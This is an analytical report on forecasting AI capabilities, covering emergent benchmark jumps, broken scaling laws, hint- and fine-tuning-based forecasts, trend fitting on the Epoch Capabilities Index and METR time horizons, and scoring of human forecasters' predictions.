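| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

Accuracy on both tasks fell between the first two models. On Hindsight Neglect it then rose far above its starting point, while on Redefine it kept falling. Someone with only the first two results for each task could not have known which trend would reverse.

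OpenAI found that GPT-4 also reversed the downward trend on Hindsight Neglect, and cited the task in its 2023 report as an example of a hard-to-predict ability. The same report contains the successful coding forecasts, so OpenAI, with full access to its own small models, could predict results on one benchmark well but not reliably forecast them on another.

### Identical runs with different results

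Forecasters usually have one training run per model size, and the result of that run can depend on chance. Training begins from random parameter values, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of different seeds and otherwise identical settings. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

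The probability that a model ended up in the successful group rose gradually with its size. Suppose this probability is 10% for a small model, 40% for a medium one and 90% for a large one, and that successful runs score 80% while failed runs score zero. The average scores are then 8%, 32% and 72%, a fairly steady rise. But a developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing scores of 0%, 0% and 80%, which look like a sudden jump.

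Zhao and colleagues also found two groups when they measured the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the split. They saw a similar pattern on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They made 80 copies of each model, replaced part of the top layers in each copy with random values, and retrained the copies on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. With 0.5 billion parameters, some copies could not produce answers in the right format and scored near zero, while others scored 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. Retraining copies takes less compute than training 80 models from scratch, but it may not produce the same variation.

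Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. On a task of repeating an earlier sequence, all ten models succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared abruptly, at different times for different seeds.

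The ability appeared suddenly when the model learned which earlier tokens to use, a pattern stored in its attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from a version of the model saved just after the jump into one saved just before it, and recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the jump is a real change inside the model, at least for simple tasks and small models.

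Because chance affects whether a run succeeds, a forecast for a single run should sometimes give the probability of success and the likely score if the run succeeds. A prediction interval around the average would be centred on a score that almost no run gets.

### A later break in the curve

Even with many seeds, the trend itself can change direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves by joining several power laws together. With one break, their formula is:

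y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c × f)

Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, and x is compute, model size or the amount of data. As x grows, y approaches the limit a, and b sets the height of the curve. The part of y above the limit shrinks with exponent c₀ before the break and c₀ + c after it. The break occurs at x = d, and f determines how gradual it is.

The value of f also determines how much warning there is. When c = 1 and a model is at a tenth of the scale where the break occurs, an f of 1 means the break has already lowered the part of y above the limit by 9%, which careful measurements might detect. With an f of 0.1, the reduction is about one part in a hundred billion, too small for any realistic measurement to detect.

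Caballero and colleagues demonstrated the problem with four-digit addition. Their curve had a break at about 415 training examples, but accurate extrapolation required results from models trained on at least 720, which is past the break. Their formula extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks they used to compare it with older formulas, but it cannot locate a sharp break if there is no sign of it in the data.

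Averaging results over training runs with different random seeds can reveal signs of progress too weak to see in a single run. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) accurately extrapolated performance on a puzzle in which a network sees 40 bits and must learn to tell whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. Networks show no visible progress on this puzzle for the first few hundred training steps. Each point in the fit was an average of more than 100 runs, and no developer could afford to train a leading model that many times.

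### Forecasts from finer measurements

The simplest way to look for an approaching jump is to measure performance more finely. The OLMo 2 forecasts used the probability of the correct answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4 coding forecasts used many attempts by small models at each problem. Repeated attempts quickly take a lot of compute on hard problems, where a model may succeed only once in 100,000 attempts.

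Wu and Lo also used their difficulty groups to forecast accuracy. Using only models below the jump, they fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged the two, and converted the result into accuracy. This captured the later rise on MMLU, arithmetic and Persian questions better than an ordinary S-curve did. However, they identified the threshold by eye and chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the opposing trends, so this was an easier test than forecasting a jump that had not happened yet.

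### Forecasts from fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues predicted when an ability would appear by giving small models extra training on the task, known as fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at an earlier stage of pretraining, and more examples moved this point earlier still. The researchers fitted a formula to the shift:

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

E is the pretraining loss at which the ability appears after fine-tuning on D examples, and the other three constants come from the fit. To forecast when the ability will appear in an ordinary model, Snell and colleagues set D to the small number of examples in a normal prompt.

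They fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model saved during training, then checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the usual unit of loss) of the actual loss. They then removed the most advanced of the small models to see how early they could make the forecast. On MMLU and GSM8K, it still worked with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test, it needed about half.

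An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which all three Llama 2 models scored below 0.2%. They predicted that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, or 4.6 times as many, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test this prediction on.

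The method predicts when scores will start to rise but not how high they will go. It may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, because fine-tuning on one task often improves only that task.

### Forecasts from hints

Hints can make a benchmark easier without changing the model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds: showing the model the beginning of a worked solution, showing it the whole solution with some words hidden, and letting a stronger "teacher" model influence its choice of each token. For small models that scored near zero without hints, scores rose smoothly as the hints got stronger.

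More help had much the same effect as more compute, so the researchers could fit one formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's compute, H is the strength of the hint and σ is the logistic function. A and B are the top and bottom of the S-curve, and F is the score of models too weak to do the task. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4, half a unit of hint has the same effect on the score as a tenfold increase in compute. Small models' scores with hints therefore help show the steep part of the curve, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

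The best test used Delphi, a family of models trained with the same recipe at 12 levels of compute. The formula, fitted with the teacher's hints to models trained on at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained on 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models without hints missed by 13 points, and adding models trained on up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points. Across Delphi and several families of finished models, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

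Random variation between training runs also affected the error here. With the teacher's hints, the average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged results over several random seeds at most levels of compute, but 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each level.

The method needs correct worked solutions, or a teacher that uses the same tokens as the small models. The forecasts were poor when the teacher was a model from the same family. The main comparison also left out cases where every model in a family scored zero, so it cannot show how often hints would lead someone to predict a jump that never comes. The large models already existed, so these were back-tests rather than forecasts registered in advance.

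### Which jumps better measurement can foresee

A sudden gain is most likely to have had earlier signs when the task has many steps and small models already do some of them correctly. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is an example, because the number of wrong digits was falling long before whole answers came out right. A larger test would also have shown that the small models sometimes got whole answers right. These measurements would have made a larger model's good score less surprising, though a precise forecast would still have been difficult.

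Jumps on multiple-choice tests are harder to foresee because finer scores still leave much uncertainty about the wrong options. Fine-tuning helped forecast results on MMLU, but only up to about four times the compute. Hints allowed forecasts much further ahead on GSM8K, where models write out their solutions. Splitting questions by difficulty can reveal changes that a flat average hides, but the forecaster still has to guess when a group's falling scores will start to rise. On Hindsight Neglect, a more precise score for the two smallest PaLM models would mostly have confirmed that performance was getting worse.

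When a jump depends on the random seed, better measurement can give the odds of success but not the result of the next run. A sharp break beyond the range of the data gives no warning unless fine-tuning or hints can bring out the ability in smaller models. Even then, the forecast assumes that the larger model will be trained the same way, so none of these techniques would have predicted the jump that came with reasoning models in 2024.

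## Extending the trend over time and measuring the departure from it

A trend over time is the simplest baseline, because it needs only scores and dates. The analyst fits a curve to past records and extends it to a later date, without knowing how large the next model will be or how its developer will train it. More compute, better algorithms and new training methods all contribute to the trend, so the forecast holds as long as their combined effect continues at the same pace and the analyst has chosen the right curve.

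### Candidate curves

In its April 2026 study *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI compared eight curves. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first result, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | one line for each of two groups of models | Can jump, change or both |
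| Line with at most one bend | two joined segments, or one line if the bend adds too little | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
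| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

The hyperbolic curve accelerates the most. If a is 120, b is 20 and t₀ is 4, the score is 125 at the start, 130 after two years, 140 after three and 160 after three and a half. The curve heads to infinity at four years, which no real score can do, so it must fail eventually, but its forecasts could still be accurate for a few months.

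The same curve means different things on different scales. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On that scale, steady doubling appears as a straight line, so an exponential curve means that the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

A curve that fits past results closely may still forecast poorly. Eleven models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, each set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table shows three of the curves fitted to the scores Epoch AI listed for these models in September 2026. Each curve is extended to 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out. That model scored 162.5.

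| Curve | Typical miss on the 11 records | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Residual of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.6 points | 158.5 | +4.0 |
| Quadratic | 1.9 points | 177.4 | −14.9 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | 0.9 points | 162.0 | +0.4 |

The quadratic fits the past data about twice as closely as the straight line, but its forecast error is almost four times as large. It extrapolates the faster progress after September 2024 as continuing acceleration, but the pace had increased once and then held steady. Fable 5's result was above, far below or almost exactly at the forecast, depending on the curve used.

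### Choosing a curve with an expanding window

Analysts usually choose a curve by back-testing with an expanding window. They fit each candidate curve to the results before a starting date and predict the later ones, then add the next result to the window and repeat until no later results remain. They choose the curve whose predictions have the smallest average error.

Epoch AI ran this test on four measures of capability: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from the WeirdML machine learning problems. The first window had to contain at least four or five results, so it ended in June 2024 for the ECI and as late as January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors for forecasts of several lengths, but decided beforehand to focus on six months. Most curves give similar forecasts over shorter periods, and few later results exist to check forecasts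 over longer ones.

The choice of data can also favor one curve over another. If developers start releasing models more often, a series with one point per record gives more weight to the recent period. Epoch AI therefore repeated the test on four versions of the data, including one with only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and one that filled in a value for every day. It also removed single results, or blocks of days, to see whether a different curve would then perform best.

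Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across three of the four measures, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The study is therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it followed any particular shape. Forecasts based on the different shapes differ most in the distant future.

WeirdML was the only measure that a single straight line fit best. On WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. That may be why progress did not speed up. But WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training can reward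 correct ones. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may not have sped up as much.

The back-test removes less hindsight than it seems to. It fits each curve without later scores, but the person who proposed separate lines for reasoning models already knew that such models existed and had done well. A forecaster in June 2024 had no reason to divide models that way. The test is therefore better evidence about which curve to extend from now on than about what anyone could have predicted in June 2024.

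### Testing for a trend break

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI tested for a change of pace without dividing models into groups. It fitted one straight line, and then two joined segments, to the scores of the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the join and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

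Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, so the test has to penalize the extra flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both add a penalty for each constant to a measure of how badly the curve fits, and lower totals are better. With 17 records, the extra slope and the date of the join add 4 points to AIC and 5.7 to BIC. The two segments still scored lower than the single line, at 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. Across 2,000 resampled versions of the data, they scored lower in 90% on AIC and about 80% on BIC.

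It is thus fairly certain that a break exists, but its size and date are uncertain. The 90% range for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1. The range for the date is March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which ends before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. The range probably ends that early because the two segments must meet. If scores jump suddenly, a continuous curve can fit the jump only by starting to climb too early. Two separate lines allow the new trend to start at a higher level, and in the April study reasoning models showed both a one-time jump and a faster pace.

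Tests for acceleration also depend on the ECI's uncertain unit, and *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from August 2026, rejects them for that reason. But the ranking of the models alone still supports a jump. In Epoch AI's September table, o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, and no non-reasoning model passed it until GPT-4.5 in late February 2025. Stretching the scale cannot change that lead of more than five months, but the faster slope afterwards does depend on the unit.

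### METR's doubling time

METR's time horizon is the longest-running series of this kind, and estimates of its growth rate have risen considerably. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 (3.9-fold growth a year) and 135 days for 2025 up to then (6.5-fold). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the estimate was 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

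A forecast based on the first estimate, one doubling every seven months, would have been far too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. At that rate, the horizon would double three times in 21 months, reaching about 7.5 hours in November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours. The longest was 3.6 times the forecast, or 1.85 doublings above it, which put it 13 months ahead of the old trend.

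This comparison is rough because the 27-hour horizon was measured on a new, harder set of tasks. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since February 2025, it would have reached about 53 hours. Either the fastest growth began later, or the new tasks give lower horizons than the old ones would have.

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the first estimates took people eight hours or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a second version with the same method and more tasks, but models almost immediately came close to the limit of what it could measure. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from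 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress even at the fastest estimated rate. When a single new model's score is that uncertain, a departure from the trend is hard to detect.

The doubling time is much more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human working times, such as ignored failures and averages from very few people. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. The slope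 would change if the error grew with task length. This could happen if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

The doublings may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

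This could make progress look faster than it was while models were crossing the easy stretch. But the best models had crossed it by October 2024, when the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached a horizon of 30 minutes. In METR's figures as Epoch AI lists them, the horizon then doubled every four months, reaching 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The fast growth continued on tasks where, by Fithian's estimate, each doubling was harder.

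### A forecast from the ECI records

The ECI table makes it possible to work through a whole forecast. Suppose an analyst in August 2025 decides to extend the line for reasoning models. Six of them had set records by then: o1-mini (136.6), o1 (142.7), Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6), o3 (147.1), o3-pro (147.5) and GPT-5 (150.0). The straight line with the smallest squared errors is:

forecast = 137.6 + 14.05 × years since 12 September 2024

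Seven more models set records by the following June. The table compares their scores with this line, with residuals calculated before rounding.

| Model | Release | Forecast | Score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 152.6 | 150.3 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.2 | 153.1 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 157.3 | 156.2 | −1.1 |
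| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.4 | 158.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 160.2 | 161.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.0 | 162.5 | +0.4 |

The average miss is 1.0 point, or less than a month of progress. This is very good for a forecast that uses only dates and reaches ten months ahead. The first four models fell below the line and the last three above it, so the pace may have picked up slightly.

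The analyst also needs a prediction interval. For a straight line, the standard error of a forecast at time t is:

standard error = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here s is the typical scatter of the records around the line, n is the number of records, the tᵢ are their dates and t̄ is the average date. The last term grows as the forecast moves away from the data, because an error in the slope shifts the forecast more at a greater distance. For these six records, s is 1.1 points. The square root is 2.0 for 9 June 2026 and 2.5 for 9 November, which gives standard errors of 2.2 and 2.8 points.

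With only six records, s is uncertain, so a 90% interval must extend 2.13 standard errors either side of the forecast instead of the usual 1.64. The interval for June runs from 157.3 to 166.8, and Fable 5 is close to its middle.

### How surprising was Claude Fable 5.2?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174. The line from August 2025 predicts 167.9 for that date, so the residual is about 6 points, or five months of progress at the line's pace. A single straight line through all the records from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have predicted 163.7, leaving a residual of 10 points.

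The 90% interval around 167.9 runs from 162.0 to 173.8, so Fable 5.2, with a published score of 174, is just outside it. The 95% interval reaches 175.6 and includes it. Epoch AI calculated an interval from all 13 reasoning-model records up to Fable 5. It refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index to include uncertainty in the scores, then added the scatter of models around each line. For 9 November, this interval runs from about 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2's score could have been anything from 173.5 to 174.5 before rounding, so it is almost exactly at the interval's upper edge. About one record in ten should be this far from the line even if nothing has changed.

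The comparison also mixes scores from two dates. The line uses scores from 1 September, while the 174 comes from November, after the revision that raised GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. If the revision raised all the top scores by 3 points, the true residual is about 3 points, or less than three months. But an increase this large may have been specific to Astra, since the average change was much smaller and GPT-5.6 Sol had risen only from 161.1 in the September table to 162 in the list Lee published. Bogaart and colleagues also placed Fable 5.2 above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra, though they called its score "just one data point". A residual between 3 and 6 points is therefore a fair estimate until someone refits the line using only November scores.

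A new model's score also has an error range. The 90% range for Fable 5 was 6.4 points wide, compared with 2.8 to 5.3 points for the earlier records used to fit the line, excluding GPT-5, whose score is fixed. The scatter of those earlier records may therefore understate how far measurement error alone can move a new model's score from the line.

Another difficulty is that the series includes only record scores. Astra had already scored 169, so a model that scored exactly what the line predicted for November would not have set a record and would have been left out. Given a standard error of 2.8 points, models that beat 169 should average about 171, and Fable 5.2 scored only 3 points above that.

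The models that scored below the trend line are missing too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July, were about 2 points below it. On 1 September the best available score was still Fable 5's 162.5, almost 3 points below the line, so part of the progress since then only brought scores back up to the trend.

Other evidence suggests that the gain was at least partly real. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR relied mainly on a machine learning task and information from Anthropic, not on the benchmarks in the ECI. Within about a week, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index. Yet when Hong (2026) tried both models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard Epoch AI expects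 of its employees.

Whether this is the start of another trend break is a separate question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to unreleased models and internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's published graph with other trend lines. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fit the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, so it remains unclear how much of the gain came from a jump and how much from a faster pace.

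Later records can distinguish between these possibilities. If Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump of 6 points and the old pace has resumed, a record model in early February 2027 should score about 177 or 178. If the pace has doubled to 28 points a year, it should score about 181. The gap between the two forecasts is hardly larger than the standard error, so the first new record may not show which is right, but the gap grows by 3.5 points every three months.

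### Splitting the gain from GPT-4 to Fable 5

The same lines can divide long-term progress into expected and surprising parts. Scores rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162.5 for Fable 5 in June 2026, a gain of 36.3 points. Epoch AI fitted one line to the ten non-reasoning records from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and another to the 13 reasoning-model records. The first line rises 6.4 points a year.

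| Part of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Old trend, continued to June 2026 | +20.7 |
| Jump to the new line in September 2024 | +4.7 |
| Faster pace along the new line | +13.5 |
| Fable 5's height above the new line | +0.5 |
| GPT-4's height above the old line | −3.2 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +36.3 |

The old trend accounts for about 21 of the 36 points, or 19 at Epoch AI's rounded rate of 6 points a year. Nearly all the rest comes from a single trend break in September 2024, which added about 18 points by June 2026. The last row is negative because the gain is measured from GPT-4, which was unusually good for its time. Every reasoning-model record up to Fable 5 stayed within about 2 points of the new line. In this account, the break was the one large surprise, and progress was predictable for almost two years afterward.

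The account relies on hindsight in several places. Epoch AI chose the two groups after seeing the results, and for simplicity it counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. It also fitted the new line to the same records it is supposed to explain. Five of the ten models in the old trend came out after the first reasoning models, and their strong scores make that trend steeper than it looked at the time.

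One way to see the effect is to compare the straight-line forecasts for Fable 5's release date that would have been made at different times. Each forecast below uses only the records that existed on the date it would have been made, but takes their scores from the September 2026 vintage.

| Records used | Points per year | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Residual of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.3 | 133.2 | +29.3 |
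| First two reasoning models (December 2024) | 22.9 | 176.5 | −14.0 |
| First three (March 2025) | 14.5 | 162.6 | −0.1 |
| First four (April 2025) | 15.6 | 164.5 | −2.0 |
| First six (August 2025) | 14.0 | 162.0 | +0.4 |

Extending the trend from just before the first reasoning models gives 133 for June 2026, with a 90% interval from about 126 to 141. By that projection, the old trend explains only about 7 of the 36 points, not 21. The line depends heavily on GPT-4 because no model beat it for almost a year, but no reasonable line through those five records reaches 162.

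Three months after the break, an analyst with data from two reasoning models would have forecast far too high a score. Adding the third record brought the forecast to within a tenth of a point of the actual score, but this was partly luck, since adding the fourth moved it away again. An analyst who recognised the new group early could therefore have made a good forecast by the spring of 2025, about half a year after the break and more than a year before Fable 5.

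## Comparing results with what forecasters said beforehand

A trend line contains only scores and dates. Forecasters can also use company announcements, conversations with researchers or a hunch about which training method will work, so their recorded predictions provide a separate test of whether a result was surprising. In January 2025, for example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven famous mathematics problems. His statement was the biggest influence on a prediction about these problems by Dan Mayland, a professional forecaster, who explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

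Written forecasts also protect against hindsight bias, because a dated forecast with a number in it lets readers check what the forecaster expected. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complained about people who respond to each new AI achievement with "no one ever denied that", although they had denied it themselves.

### How to score a forecast

For a yes-or-no event, the forecast is a probability, and a common measure of its error is the Brier score:

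Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 40% scores 0.36 and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. A single bad score is weak evidence of a bad forecaster, because events with a true probability of 10% happen about one time in ten.

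A forecaster can give a probability distribution for a number such as a benchmark score, and the percentile where the actual result falls shows how surprising it was. If the forecasts are well calibrated, half of all results should fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If results keep landing above the 90th percentile, the forecaster is predicting too little progress or is too confident.

Another test compares the forecaster with a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change or that the trend will continue:

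skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / simple rule's error)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than the rule has a skill of 0. Suppose a benchmark's record is 40%, extending the trend gives 58%, a forecaster predicts 60% and the result is 65%. The forecaster's skill is 0.8 against the assumption of no change but only 0.29 against the trend, because extending the trend would have predicted most of the gain.

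### Language models outrun the forecasts

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt ran one of the first contests on AI benchmarks, with forecasters from the prediction company Hypermind. Many were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. They predicted what the best scores would be in June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence compared their predictions with the results.

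| Benchmark | Score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | +11 points |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% | +37 points |

The gain on MATH was about seven times as large as predicted, and the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than they did. Extending a trend would not have helped much either, because "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. It said that substantial progress would require better algorithms.

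Steinhardt's forecasts were much better the following year. GPT-4's MMLU score fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark, and the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH. These results show that a researcher who had just been badly wrong could adjust, though two are too few to establish that he is well calibrated.

The largest test from this period is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four AI results, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests reading comprehension of long texts.

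| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The July 2025 olympiad result surprised both groups most. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 on it, and experts had 0.84.

Better language models raise all four scores together, so the results were not independent. Multiplying the forecast probabilities, which gives about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, therefore understates the chance of all four happening. That chance cannot exceed the chance of the least likely result, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more severely.

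The same forecasters overestimated progress in other technologies. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Their low AI forecasts therefore didn't come from a general habit of underestimating technological progress.

Across all 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that these simple algorithms benefited from questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have produced very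 inaccurate forecasts for the AI benchmarks.

Researchers also made forecasts about abilities that no benchmark measured well. Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed machine learning experts in 2016. Their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, though language and programming advanced faster than they expected, and robotics and game playing advanced more slowly. In a second survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, experts thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay.

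### The forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, some groups of forecasters were predicting progress at much closer to its actual pace. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict five benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and 421 took part. The benchmarks were FrontierMath, Cybench, RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a set of simple tasks on a computer desktop. The table uses the results that Epoch AI published. The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was open.

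| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Residual | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | 0.96 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 0.94 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | 0.74 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | 0.23 |

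All five medians beat the no-change rule. The SWE-bench Verified forecast missed by only 7 points but has the lowest skill, because the score rose just 9 points from o3's result. In log-odds, that miss is about as large as the 12.6-point miss on OSWorld (0.55 against 0.57).

A few people predicted average RE-Bench scores above the maximum possible, which is about 1.82 across its seven problems. They probably hadn't checked the maximum.

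The timing of the forecasts matters too. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their predictions before the o3 announcement. The latest FrontierMath score at that point was 2%, so a forecast of 40% would have required much more foresight than the same forecast made after the announcement.

Cotra was among those early forecasters and finished third overall. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported having overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. So the Cybench result, which was 20 points above the median forecast, fell short of Cotra's. An average can hide this kind of disagreement, and the same result may surprise different forecasters in opposite directions.

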